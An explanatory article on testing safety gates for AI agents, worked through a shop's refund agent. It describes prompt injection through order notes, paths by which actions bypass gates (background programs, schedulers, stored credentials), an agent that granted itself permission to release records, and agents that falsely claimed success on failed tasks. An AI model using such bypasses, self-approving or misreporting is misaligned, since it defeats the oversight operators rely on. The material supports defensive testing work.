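# Testing safety gates for AI agents: injected attacks, revocation tests and watchdog tests

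## What a safety gate does and what the three kinds of test ask

A safety gate is software outside an AI model that permits, holds or refuses an AI agent's actions before they take effect. An AI agent here means a language model that a developer has connected to tools, which are functions for tasks such as looking up a record, paying money or sending a message. The model's output determines which actions the agent attempts, and the gate checks them against rules that its owner wrote beforehand.

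Testers examine a safety gate in three ways. They inject forbidden actions and check whether the gate stops them. They withdraw a permission while the agent is working and record what still happens. They also make the agent or the gate hang or crash and check whether a watchdog reacts. A watchdog is a separate process that acts when an expected signal is missing or a deadline passes. The field is young, and much of the evidence comes from 2026 preprints, often by the people who built the gate under test, so their numbers deserve caution.

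### From model output to effect

A language model only produces output. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer supplies a list of tools and the form of input each one takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments. The software around the model, known as the harness, reads this request, sends it to the service that does the work, and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues, and the loop repeats until it gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. An effect is a change outside the agent, such as money paid, a message sent or a file written.

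The example throughout is an online shop with a refund agent. The agent has three tools. The read_order tool fetches the record of an order, including any note the customer left. The issue_refund tool requests a refund from the payment service, given an order number, an amount and a destination account. The send_email tool sends an email to the customer. The shop lets the agent refund up to £100 by itself and requires a person's approval for anything above that. An operator can withdraw the agent's permission to issue refunds at any time.

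Suppose a customer complains that a £40 lamp is broken. The model outputs a call to read_order, the harness fetches the record, and the record confirms the purchase. The model then outputs a call to issue_refund for £40. No money moves until the harness passes this call to the payment service and the service acts on it, so the gate belongs between the model's call and the payment.

A safety gate can sit in several places, which a later section compares. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run a user's script before a tool call, and the script can block the call. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes both a wrapper around the individual tools and a gateway in front of all of them. The design in *Kairos* (2026) places the gate lower still, where the host machine sends and receives data. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends putting the check next to the tool that causes the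 effect, because some of the agent-level checks in OpenAI's toolkit run only for the first or last agent in a chain.

Wherever the gate sits, it has to check an action before the action takes effect, because some effects, such as a sent email, can't be undone. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) compared their own gate with a second model that reviewed the agent's messages after the tools had run. Protected data reached the agent or its answers, or a forbidden change went through, in 58.6% of the trials with the reviewer and in none with the gate. Tools that the model's provider runs on its own servers are harder for a shop to gate, because they have usually finished by the time the shop's software receives the response.

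A gate commonly has three possible answers, which GitHub's interface for checks before a tool call names "allow", "deny" and "ask". Aravind's gate has the same three. "Ask" means that the gate holds the call for a person to decide. In OpenAI's toolkit, the run then records an interruption instead of executing the call, and the same run resumes from its stored state after the application approves or rejects the call, possibly much later. *Kairos* explains that without this middle answer a gate will either block honest work or let attacks through, because whether an action is legitimate often depends on where information came from and what the user intended. The refund agent's gate permits a £40 refund, holds a £150 refund for the supervisor, and refuses it if the supervisor says no. Some gates can also rewrite a call, for instance by lowering an amount.

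### Prompt injection, and why a written rule is no gate

The refund agent reads text that strangers wrote. A customer could write an instruction to refund £400 in the note field of an order. When read_order returns the record, the model receives that note in the same stream of text as the shop's own instructions and may act on it. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction.

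David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the flaw is hard to repair. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can keep the two apart permanently. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. He recommends treating the model as "inherently confusable" and assuming that a successful attacker has direct use of its tools. In the shop's case, a stranger could pay out money and send email in its name. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar flaw in a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Through this flaw, called EchoLeak and since patched, a crafted email could expose a user's data without the user clicking anything.

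Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures from July 2026 in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in Anthropic's tests of browser agents, which covered 129 scenarios. Schneier on Security still holds that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol a failure rate of about 0.05% against attacks that arrive directly through chat, and higher rates against attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, which the refund agent works on all day. Anyone who can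 place an order can also make repeated attempts with little effort.

The simplest defence is to write the rule, such as "never refund more than £100 without approval", into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. But the rule is then only more text for the model, so the same model that might misread the task also has to enforce the limit. Millstone and colleagues, who work for the data company Redpanda, tested this with four models on simulated ticketing systems. Without written rules, the agents completed a forbidden change in 8.1% of trials. With six rules in the prompt the figure was 5.5%, and with the company's gate added it was zero. The rules also reduced the share of final answers containing exact protected values from 27.5% to 3.7%, but the share of trials in which protected data reached the model fell only from 55.1% to 52.1%.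 They chose tasks in which the policy ought to intervene, so none of these rates describes ordinary traffic.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a company's preprint about its own gate, tested a 26-billion-parameter model as a retail customer-service agent with the shop's policy in its system prompt. Without the gate, 188 of the 611 tool calls that changed something (30.8%) broke a clause of the policy. With the gate, 40 of 582 did (6.9%). These rates depend heavily on how strictly one reads the clause that requires the customer's confirmation. If one "yes" may cover a whole batch of announced changes, the rates are 13.6% without the gate and 5.3% with it.

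An explicit prohibition works better than a long policy, but agents still sometimes violate it. Leong (2026), in the single-author preprint *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, gave 15 models a system prompt that forbade deleting files, then asked them to delete some. They issued the forbidden call in 1.76% of 7,500 trials. Agents can also break rules when no attacker is involved. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), the harness pressed agents to complete their work, and in 439 matched pairs of runs the agent broke a written rule only under that pressure. Half of these violations came before the harness sent any reminders, when the agent had only its opening instructions to finish the job.

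### The three questions

An attack test checks whether the gate refuses a forbidden refund. The tester submits a call to issue_refund for £400 with no approval, then checks the payment service's records to see whether money moved. The stated goal of *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such rules, is to block calls that violate the installed policy even when the agent proposes them deliberately. Since the reason for the call doesn't matter, the tester can leave the model out. Aravind sent 14 prepared tool calls straight to his own gate and got the expected result for 13. For the other, the gate refused a deletion that it should have held for approval. That error is on the safe side, but in the shop it would mean that a £150 refund was refused without a supervisor ever seeing it.

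Attack tests can only find what someone thought to forbid. Of the 40 violations that got past the gate in the *NOMOS* retail test, 21 fell under two clauses that were missing from the gate's rules, and one of those clauses concerned the destination of refunds. The refund agent's gate has the same gap if it checks only amounts, because a £60 refund to a stranger's account is well under the limit and would pass.

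Revocation means withdrawing a permission that someone validly granted, and a revocation test checks whether refunds stop when that happens mid-run. Suppose the operator suspects a wave of fraud and withdraws the refund permission at 14:00, when the agent is halfway through a dozen complaints. The tester checks whether any refunds go out after that and, if so, how long after 14:00 the last one goes out. Held calls need particular attention, because the gate might have held a £150 refund at 13:50 and a supervisor who has not heard about the withdrawal might approve it at 14:10. The version that Millstone and colleagues released has this kind of gap, because it does not cancel a pending approval when the policy changes. They list this as a limitation and did not test it, but they write that their production system ties each approval to the version of the policy in force.

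The last kind of test checks whether anything acts when the agent loops or the gate crashes. An agent can loop without hostile input. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested seven models on four tasks, one of which was to compute an average from a file. Llama-3.1 got the right answer early but kept issuing the identical call, meeting the paper's criterion of three or more in a row. The other six did not loop on that task, but several, including GPT-4o, did on tasks that put them under ethical pressure. The evidence is thin, since each model ran the harmless task only once and the models are now old, but it does show the kind of fault a gate can miss. If the refund agent calls read_order 300 times for the same lamp, each call is legitimate, and a gate that judges each call by itself will permit them all. Stopping the run takes a watchdog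 that counts repetitions or enforces a deadline.

If a gate crashes, the harness must still either refuse the next call, which is called failing closed, or let it through, which is called failing open. OpenAI's guide tells developers of cybersecurity agents to fail closed when a review times out or becomes unavailable. Not every interface does this by default. In GitHub's, a check that returns nothing counts as permission, so a script that ends without a decision, perhaps through a programmer's oversight, allows the call.

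Passing one of these tests is little evidence that a gate will pass the others. Suppose the shop's gate copies the list of permissions when a run starts, at 10:00, and works from the copy. It refuses every £400 refund that a tester injects. The operator withdraws the refund permission at 10:04, but the gate permits a £40 refund at 10:05 because the copy still lists the permission. The developers fix this by making the gate look up the permission for each call, and it then passes the revocation test too. But when the gate's process crashes, the harness waits five seconds for an answer, receives none, and dispatches the next refund. Conversely, a gate may stop permitting refunds within a second of a withdrawal and fail closed in every crash, yet permit a £60 payment to the stranger's account because nobody wrote a rule about destinations.

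### Where the methods come from

The safety gate descends from the reference monitor, a 1970s computer security concept in which one component checks every attempt by a program to reach a protected resource. *Causality Laundering* (2026) applies the monitor's three classical properties to tool calls. The first is complete mediation: every action that can cause a protected effect passes through the gate. The monitor must also be tamper-proof, so that the agent cannot alter the rules, and verifiable, which in practice means simple enough for people to analyse and test. Attack tests probe the first two properties. Revocation also depends on complete mediation, since a monitor that checks the current permissions at every access will apply a withdrawal at the next one, while a monitor that relies on an old copy, like the shop's from 10:00, can miss it.

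In fault injection, engineers deliberately introduce a fault under controlled conditions and observe whether the system detects it and recovers. For this method, Yu, Carroll and Bentley cite a 1990 paper by Arlat and colleagues on validating dependable systems. Watchdogs come from the same tradition. The simplest is a timer that restarts a machine unless the running program resets it in time. Real-time and distributed systems routinely use watchdogs to catch programs that stay busy without making progress. A related design, the Simplex architecture, resembles an agent behind a gate in that it pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one that can override it.

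The older methods apply to language-model agents only up to a point. Yu, Carroll and Bentley point out that these agents' failures do not stem from broken hardware or explicit errors of logic, and they regard adapting the methods as an open question. A timer can catch a stuck process because the process stops sending its signal, but the agent that recomputed its average kept sending well-formed calls until it reached the limit of ten turns.

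## Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

Before running any of these tests, the tester writes down what would count as a failure, because it's easy, after seeing the results, to choose a definition that lets the gate pass. *AgentEval* (2026) graded 192 runs of retail agents in two ways. The agent completed the return it was supposed to handle in 187 runs, and 177 runs succeeded under the benchmark's own grading of the whole task. Both figures are valid, so a tester who chose between them afterwards could report the higher one.

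Testers first name the effects that the gate protects, then list the components they will trust without testing. They then write each property as a predicate and finalize the predicates before the first run.

### From protected effects to predicates

The refund agent's gate controls two effects, money leaving the shop's account and email leaving the shop. The list contains effects rather than tools because money may be able to leave by a route other than issue_refund. Reading an order is not on the list because it changes nothing outside the agent, though the customer details it returns can later leave in an email.

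The trusted components are those that the test assumes to work and does not check. For the shop, they are the host machine that runs the gate, the identity system that establishes who is a supervisor, the tool adapters that translate permitted calls into requests to the payment service, and the approval channel that carries a supervisor's answer back to the gate. If an adapter turned £40 into £400, the payment sent would differ from the one the gate approved. The gate would be working as designed if it allowed a £150 refund that a thief had approved with a supervisor's password.

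*EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes such a list for its 450 attack tasks against agents that work with files, tools and other services. The attacker may plant content that the agent will read, but can't alter the harness, the environment's configuration or the verifier, call tools directly, or forge evidence. A gate test should assume fewer limits on the attacker. Its scripted attacks call tools directly, so the test should treat the agent and its model as untrusted.

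In this kind of testing, a predicate is a statement that one recorded run can make false. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) wrote four duties from European data-protection law as predicates and tested them on four agents, including a shop assistant with a refund tool. The right to erasure became the rule that, after an erasure event for a person, no event discloses that person's identifier. When a run breaks the rule, the check returns the two events that prove it, and no later event can repair the violation. Likewise, a run with a wrongful refund still fails if the shop recovers the money an hour later.

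Three vague claims about the refund agent become predicates as follows.

| Claim | Predicate | Records that can make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Large refunds need approval. | The total refunded on an order never exceeds £100 unless the approval channel has already recorded a supervisor's approval of that order, amount and destination account. | Payment ledger, approval records |
| A supervisor can stop a refund. | No refund commits after the approval channel has recorded the supervisor's rejection of it. | Payment ledger, approval records |
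| The agent keeps customers' details private. | No email carries details from an order to any address except the one on that order. | Mail server's records, order records |

The approval predicate applies to the total refunded on an order because a limit on single refunds would allow any number of small ones. It also requires a record from the approval channel, so a note in the order saying that a supervisor has approved the refund does not count as approval. Similarly, Kahani and colleagues treat consent as something only the application's own consent mechanism can create, so a customer's message saying that he consented yesterday does not count as consent.

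The rejection predicate depends on the commit point, the moment after which issue_refund can no longer withdraw the payment by itself. A refund that commits one second before the rejection doesn't violate the predicate. But the commit and rejection times come from different systems, whose clocks may differ by more than a second, so the tester has to measure that difference and treat the result as undecided if the gap between the two times is smaller.

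Some claims need a number, such as a time limit, before they can become predicates. No finite recording can refute "the agent will eventually stop", because the agent might stop after the recording ends. Adding a time limit produces a claim that a recording can refute, such as "no refund commits more than five seconds after the order to stop". Later sections apply the same form to eight execution invariants and to four clauses that define a completed stop.

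Fixing the predicates means giving them a version and not changing them while the tests run. *EvoRiskBench* fixes each case's inputs, planted content, environment and success conditions before execution, and any change creates a new version that needs validating again. If the shop's tester finds a badly worded predicate halfway through, they should correct it and rerun every test that used it.

### Where the oracle looks

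The oracle is the independent check that determines from observed effects whether a test passed. For a refund, it should read the payment service's ledger, which records whether the money moved. Other records are easier to get, but each can be wrong about whether the refund happened.

The gate's own log can't prove that an action was blocked, because it lists only the gate's decisions. The harness might have dispatched a refused call anyway, or the payment might have gone out by a route that the gate did not check. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) address this in *guardscope*, a tool that measures which actions a control checks. It treats the control's decision records as claims, and accepts a denial only if a separate sensor in the operating system confirms that the action did not happen. Without that sensor, the tool still runs but labels all its output as unverified.

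The agent's reply is worse evidence. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined runs in which agents had failed their tasks. In customer-service settings where only the agent could act on the records, it claimed success in 45–48% of the failures. The share was only 3% in a telecom setting where the simulated customer could act too, but a tester can't know beforehand which kind of setting the shop resembles. A task status can also be wrong, because the harness may mark a refund as failed if the payment service moves the money and its confirmation then times out.

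Having a second language model read the transcript doesn't solve the problem. Advani tried five models as judges, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges relied on cues such as confident closing language. But *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found in a randomised test on software patches that adding the agent's closing message did not make judges accept more bad patches on average. Those judges could see the patch itself, whereas a judge given only the refund agent's transcript can't see the ledger.

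*EvoRiskBench* counts an attack as successful only when evidence confirms the target effect. An attempt is not enough, nor is text in which the agent agrees to the attack. The evidence includes the agent's trajectory, the final state of the environment, and Windows records of processes and network connections. This rule prevents exaggerated claims of success, but the result is binary, so an unconfirmed attack counts as failed. A tester who used the rule unchanged for a safety gate would credit the gate with stopping every unconfirmed attack.

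Kahani and colleagues separate the oracle from the defence in another way. Their monitor blocks calls that break its predicates, and the oracle, a separate procedure that never runs those predicates, decides whether the attack worked. For instance, it might check whether a marketing email call went through without recorded consent. This separation guards against a single coding mistake affecting both the monitor and its grade. However, the oracle reads a trace from which the monitor has already removed the calls it blocked. If a tool executed a blocked call anyway, the call would not appear in the trace and the oracle would not detect it. Kahani and colleagues report zero successful attacks for their own monitor when it labels all data correctly, but this result covers only the monitor's decisions and doesn't establish which effects were committed.

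They also gave a third judge, a language model, the text of the law and 251 of the violations. It agreed with the oracle on 88% of the violations overall but on only 71% of those about consent. They attribute the lower agreement to real ambiguity about when consent is necessary. The shop can expect similar disagreement over any predicate whose terms two supervisors would read differently.

### Instruments

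An effect ledger is a record kept by the service that performs the effect. The shop's tester can use a test account at the payment service and a mail server that stores every message without delivering it.

Decoy tools stand in for tools that are too dangerous or expensive to run. A decoy `issue_refund` records the call and returns a plausible answer without moving any money. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation toolkit, can run an agent entirely against decoys. A decoy shows whether a forbidden call got past the gate, but it can't show how the real payment service handles a late cancellation, so checking the rejection predicate requires the test account.

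A synthetic secret is invented data that exists nowhere else. For example, the tester puts a made-up phone number in one customer's order and searches all outgoing mail for it. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of attacks on coding agents, uses synthetic secrets and checks at the receiving end whether they arrived. An exact search will miss a secret that the agent has reworded, so a number or code works better than a sentence.

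Kernel event records come from the core of the operating system and list the processes that start, the files they open and the connections they make. They include actions that never took the form of a tool call. But they carry no contents, as Toyoda and colleagues point out, and they include unrelated programs. A kernel record could show that the agent's machine contacted the payment service, but not whether the refund was £40 or £400.

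The check that decides whether a run passed also needs to be tested. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) audited the scoring function of a widely used agent benchmark. The function works out the correct answer by replaying a reference solution in the database, and it never restores the previous state. Chen's harness scored each run after the session had ended, so it read the state left by the reference solution instead of the agent. It recorded 4,194 database passes in 4,320 runs, but a replay on a clean database gave 2,883. The benchmark's own runner was unaffected because it doesn't read the database a second time.

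Chen's remedy includes runs with known answers, in which a run that accomplishes nothing must fail and the reference solution must pass. For the shop, the tester manually enters an unapproved £400 refund in the test account and checks that the oracle reports a violation. The tester then gives the oracle an empty ledger and checks that it reports no violation.

### Three outcomes, and a separate score for the record

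A test of the gate has three possible results. The effect counts as having occurred if the ledger shows it, regardless of what the gate's log contains. It counts as prevented if the forbidden call demonstrably reached the gate, the gate refused or held the call, and a working ledger still shows no effect after the longest time the service could have taken to carry out the call. In all other cases, the result is indeterminate.

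An attempt that never ran must be counted as indeterminate, because the gate had nothing to stop. Zhu and colleagues had this problem when they tested a setting that marks a project folder as untrusted. Across five coding agents, the setting cut the share of attack checks that succeeded from 75.3% to 40.3%. But one of the five, Gemini CLI, refused to start in all 40 of its trials with the setting on, so no attack succeeded and it completed no work. Among the other four agents, the share with the setting on was 50.4%. Refusing to start is a form of protection, but it doesn't show how the setting affects attacks on a running agent.

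A refusal by the model has the same effect on a gate's score. In *EvoRiskBench*, only 4.44% of attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded, partly because its safety mechanisms often refused or interrupted the work. Kahani and colleagues label such cases "model-refused" and count them separately from "blocked" ones. The gate must also be running before the test begins. Toyoda and colleagues first send one action that the policy has to deny, and start measuring only after the gate has denied it and recorded the denial.

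Evaluators disagree about how to treat indeterminate results when they calculate a rate. Zhu and colleagues report them but leave them out of the denominator, while *AgentEval* keeps unresolved runs in. If they are left out, losing the evidence of a failure raises the score. A better method, which Chen describes and Gao and Zhou used in a 2026 audit, is to report a range. With P passes and U unknowns among N runs, the range goes from P/N, if every unknown had failed, to (P+U)/N, if every unknown had passed. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of online merchants, uses similar bounds and warns that they aren't confidence intervals.

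The tester scores the audit record separately, because a gate can stop a payment and still keep a useless record of it. For each decision, the tester checks whether the record identifies the call, the rule and its version, the time, and any supervisor who answered. A log's existence alone is weak evidence. In *DEMM-Bench* (2026), checking only for the presence of a trace overstated the evidence in 75% of the 64 cases, and checking only for a ledger overstated it in 50%. If the gate refuses a £400 refund but logs it as allowed, the tester scores the effect as "prevented" and the record as "failed".

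### Control runs and a worked example

Each attack has two control runs. One repeats the attack without the gate, in a test environment, to establish that the attack works. Kahani and colleagues found that three of the 32 combinations of agent, attack type and prompt set had a 0% success rate with no defence, so a 0% rate with the monitor running doesn't show that the monitor stopped the attack in those cases. To make the comparison fair, they queried the model once for each conversation and replayed its stored output under every defence.

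The other control runs the gate without an attack, to test whether legitimate work still gets done. A simple keyword filter in the same study stopped every attempt to make a bank's agent collect excessive personal data. It also blocked something in 98% of ordinary conversations with that agent, because opening a bank account requires much of the data on the filter's list.

Suppose the shop's tester now makes ten attempts against each of the three predicates. The figures are invented.

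| Forbidden effect | Occurred | Prevented | Indeterminate | Occurred without the gate | Legitimate task completed with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £400 refund without approval | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Refund after a recorded rejection | 3 | 6 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Email with another customer's details | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 3 | 16 | 11 | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

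Counting every run without a forbidden effect as a pass gives 27 out of 30, or 90%, but eleven of those 27 runs don't show whether the gate worked. In ten of them, send_email crashed on starting in the test environment, so the forbidden emails never reached the gate. The control runs reveal this fault because no email went out without the gate either, and the legitimate emails also failed. In the eleventh, a rejection run, the refund and the rejection were closer together than the difference between the two clocks, so the timestamps can't establish which came first. Treating these eleven runs as unknown, the gate prevented between 53% and 90% of the forbidden effects.

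Even that range is less useful than the separate rows. The gate fails on rejections whatever its overall rate, because three refunds were committed after a supervisor had rejected them, and one would have been enough to make the predicate false. Ten attempts at unapproved large refunds produced no violations. The tester has no usable result yet for customers' details, and has to repair send_email and rerun the same ten attempts. The gate also wrongly blocked two refunds that a supervisor had approved, which the developers need to fix too.

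## Checking which actions reach the gate

In the worked example, send_email crashed before the forbidden emails reached the gate, so none were sent. An action that takes effect without reaching the gate is more dangerous. The gate can't refuse it, and a test that sends every forbidden refund through issue_refund won't detect it. Testers therefore find out which actions reach the gate before they measure how well it decides.

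Complete mediation, the reference monitor's first property, means that money can't leave the shop's account by a route that avoids the gate. This depends on the agent's credentials as much as its tools. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, treats mediation as incomplete if the agent keeps separate access to its tools, such as through credentials available on its machine. If the payment service's key is in a file on the refund agent's machine, any code running there can pay out money without a tool call. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) explicitly makes SoundGate's guarantees conditional on complete mediation. SoundGate is a gate outside the agent's software, covered in a later section.

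Developers often count the paths themselves, and they can get the count wrong. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a gate in the kernel of an experimental operating system. Son first claimed that all 123 paths went through the gate, but withdrew the claim after a rebuilt test found 59 paths, only 43 of which went through it. Ten of the other 16 need no check, because they only read metadata or touch no protected resource. The remaining six, which include functions for fetching data and sending messages, reach protected resources without a check.

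### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to compare such claims with what the operating system records. They first listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can become an action, starting from the routes that actions take in real harnesses. They compiled the list with two AI models, and each side proposed paths and reviewed the others' proposals. There is no proof that the list is complete, but it is much longer than the list of tools most developers would start from.

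The table groups the paths into nine families. A tool server is a separate program that provides tools to the harness, over the network or on the same machine. A gateway is a gate on the connection between the harness and its tool servers.

| Family | Path | Which gates outside the kernel check it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | A tool changes only the harness's own memory | Gates in the harness |
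| | The harness's own code writes a file or opens a connection | None |
| Started programs | A program runs and ends within one tool call | Gates in the harness |
| | A background program outlives the call | None |
| Network | The agent's software connects directly to an outside service | None, but a firewall can prevent it |
| | The agent's software contacts a local helper that acts or passes the request on | None |
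| Remote tool server | The harness calls a tool over the network | Gateways and gates in the harness |
| Local tool server | The harness calls a tool through a pipe to another program | Gates in the harness, and gateways that also cover local servers |
| | The harness calls a tool through another local channel | The same |
| Nested call | A tool itself calls a tool server | A gateway, if the inner call goes through it |
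| Delegation | The agent hands work to another agent | Depends on whether the second agent is behind the same gate |
| Deferred work | The agent leaves a task with a scheduler | None |
| No tool call | The harness acts on the model's text directly | None, but a firewall can prevent resulting connections |
| | The harness sends a tool server some other kind of request | A gateway, if it evaluates such requests |
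| | A tool server sends a request back to the harness | None |

When the harness starts a program that ends with the tool call, the check on the call covers what the program does. If the program keeps running in the background, nothing checks its later operations. Similarly, a harness can check a call to a tool that writes files, but it can't monitor what the tool's code then does.

Toyoda and colleagues also identified eight gate placements, including one with no gate. For each placement, the counts below include only the paths that the gate checks in every deployment.

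| Placement | Paths checked, of 15 | What the gate can read |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | The content of each tool request |
| The same, with direct outside connections blocked | 1, and 1 prevented | The same |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3, and 1 prevented | The same |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
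| Harness permissions plus a gateway | 5 | All of the above |
| A policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | Argument values |
| The kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

An action is "checked" if it reaches a point where the gate makes a decision, and "bypassed" if it meets neither such a point nor any other barrier. It is "prevented" if something outside the gate's policy, such as a firewall, blocks it. In the attack scores above, "prevented" also covered effects that the gate itself blocked.

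Five paths bypass every placement in the table except the kernel, in the last row: direct operations by the harness's own code, local helpers, schedulers, background programs, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. Combining the other placements doesn't help, because none of them checks any of the five. Adding a gateway to harness permissions, for example, gives the gates more data to inspect, but the same five paths still bypass them. Most of the deployed products that Toyoda and colleagues classified use the placements with narrower coverage, and gateways are the largest group.

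### How guardscope measures coverage

The analysis above predicts what a gate can check, and guardscope then measures a real deployment by running a fixed workload of 15 actions through its harness. These actions do not correspond one to one to the 15 paths. Seven are calls to remote or local tool servers, and the other eight are direct network connections, program launches, file writes and uses of credentials. The test program feeds prepared actions to the harness without using a model, so every run attempts the same actions and a missing action can't be the result of a model's refusal.

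Before measuring anything, the test program runs the must-deny check, in which the gate has to refuse and record one forbidden action. It repeats the check for each point where a gate makes decisions. This is needed because a gate's process can be running before it has loaded its policy or connected to the harness, and actions sent during that time would look like bypasses. The refund agent's tester, for example, can submit an unapproved £400 refund and wait for both the refusal and the log entry. The entry also confirms that the log works, which the tester needs to know before treating an empty log as evidence.

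The test program then opens the measurement window, plays the actions, closes the window and collects the records. Neither the gate nor the harness can open or close the window. Each tool call carries an identifier that the gate must copy into its record, so guardscope can detect a record with an invented identifier. An action that bypasses the gate leaves no such record, so guardscope fixes its target in advance, such as a particular file or address, and looks for that target among the kernel events.

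Comparing the two sets of records classifies each action. An action counts as checked if the gate has a decision for it and the kernel events match that decision. It counts as bypassed if the kernel recorded it but the gate has no decision for it. Actions that the evidence can't settle remain indeterminate. Each placement gets a trial run before the one that counts, because a harness writes files when it first starts and these would appear as unexplained events.

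### What the gates checked and missed

A gateway for remote tool servers produced decisions only for calls to those servers. The kernel sensor confirmed that blocking outside connections prevented two direct network actions. Putting the local tool servers behind the gateway too let it control both local and remote tool calls.

Harness permissions plus a gateway checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any policy decision. Harness permissions alone covered the same two kinds of tool call and no other kinds of action, so adding the gateway did not widen coverage. An operator who looked only at the gates' logs would have seen a decision for every tool call and no sign of the other eight actions.

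To test a gate in the kernel, Toyoda and colleagues used ActPlane, a policy engine that watches programs, files and network connections (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, *ActPlane*, 2026). It checked seven actions, allowing six and stopping one by killing a program as it started. It missed eight: all seven tool calls and one network message of a type it doesn't monitor. The analysis had predicted that a kernel gate could check tool calls. Toyoda and colleagues treat that prediction as an upper limit, because a kernel gate can check an operation only if its developers installed a hook (a point of inspection) for it. Running in the kernel therefore doesn't guarantee that a product covers 13 paths.

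Harness permissions and a gateway checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the eight actions that they missed. Together, they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, though no run combined them. Toyoda and colleagues recommend this kind of pairing.

The analysis covers 15 paths, but the 15 actions tested used only four of them: remote tool calls, local tool calls through a pipe, direct operations by the harness's code, and direct network connections. The test used one of the five paths that only a kernel gate can check, so the finding about the other four rests on the design rather than on measurements. The second real harness ran with only one placement, and its counts there matched the first harness's.

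The gate can also make the wrong decision on an action that counts as "checked". A gate that approved every refund would have full coverage if every refund passed through it. The attack tests in the next sections measure whether the gate's decisions are correct.

### Listing tools by effect

A rule can miss some tool calls even when every call passes through the gate. This happens when several tools can produce the same effect but the developers have applied the rule to only some of them.

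Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues found this fault in their own monitor, as they report in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026). They tested the monitor in simulation on agents that plan tasks such as medical evacuation. One of its rules keeps casualty records out of unauthorised systems, but three tools, which created, copied or summarised records, could place a record somewhere without triggering that rule. An attack that the monitor normally blocked could therefore achieve the same result by using another tool or by making its calls in a different order.

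They discovered these gaps only after completing the rest of their evaluation. An audit of equivalent tools revealed one, a test that changed the order of calls revealed another, and a live agent happened upon the third by itself. So they wrote a systematic test that tries to put a record in a forbidden location with every tool that can place one, and requires a refusal each time. All five such tools now pass. They repeated their experiments with the corrected monitor, but they do not claim that the audit found every gap.

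They conclude that correct rules don't guarantee complete enforcement, which depends on the whole set of tools. A tester who lists tools by name will test issue_refund against the refund rule and send_email against the email rule. It is better to start with an effect and check every tool, credential and connected system to see whether it could cause that effect.

In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) organises such a list into seven families of effects, including files, network services, memory and delegation to other agents. Each family has a check to confirm that alternative routes fail. For network services, for example, the normal client program's policy must also apply to any other client. Santos-Grueiro claims no protection for any route that a deployment leaves outside the gate.

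Santos-Grueiro also warns that text can trigger an action later, when a bot or another agent reads it. Suppose the shop's accounts department has a mailbox that automatically pays refunds requested by email. Then send_email can move money, so it belongs on the payments list as well as the email list.

The same goes for tools that can create an approval. In the evacuation simulation, the agent could use the operation that grants permission to release a record. It granted itself permission, which satisfied the rule requiring it, and released the record. Kekatos and colleagues now record who issued each permission and ignore any that the agent issued. For the refund agent, a tool that could write to the approval records would belong under payments even though it never contacts the payment service.

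### Coverage against understanding

A gate in the kernel covers the most actions but has the least information about what they mean. Zheng and colleagues built ActPlane because checks on tool calls miss a tool's indirect effects, such as a command inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. They tested it on 190 recorded situations, and it detected 77.2% of the 114 that contained a violation. Three alternatives that work above the kernel, including one that matches patterns in tool calls, detected between 34% and 40%. These alternatives detected almost no violations when the forbidden effect happened inside another program or behind a harmless-looking command. The figures come from the developers' own benchmark, but guardscope's results show the same weakness in gates that check only tool calls.

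ActPlane did less well with effects outside the agent's machine. Zheng and colleagues ran it on another group's benchmark of 361 safety tasks. The unrestrained agent did something unsafe in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of those. The 28 it missed were harmful messages, unsafe file contents, and changes inside connected services, such as a database edit. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

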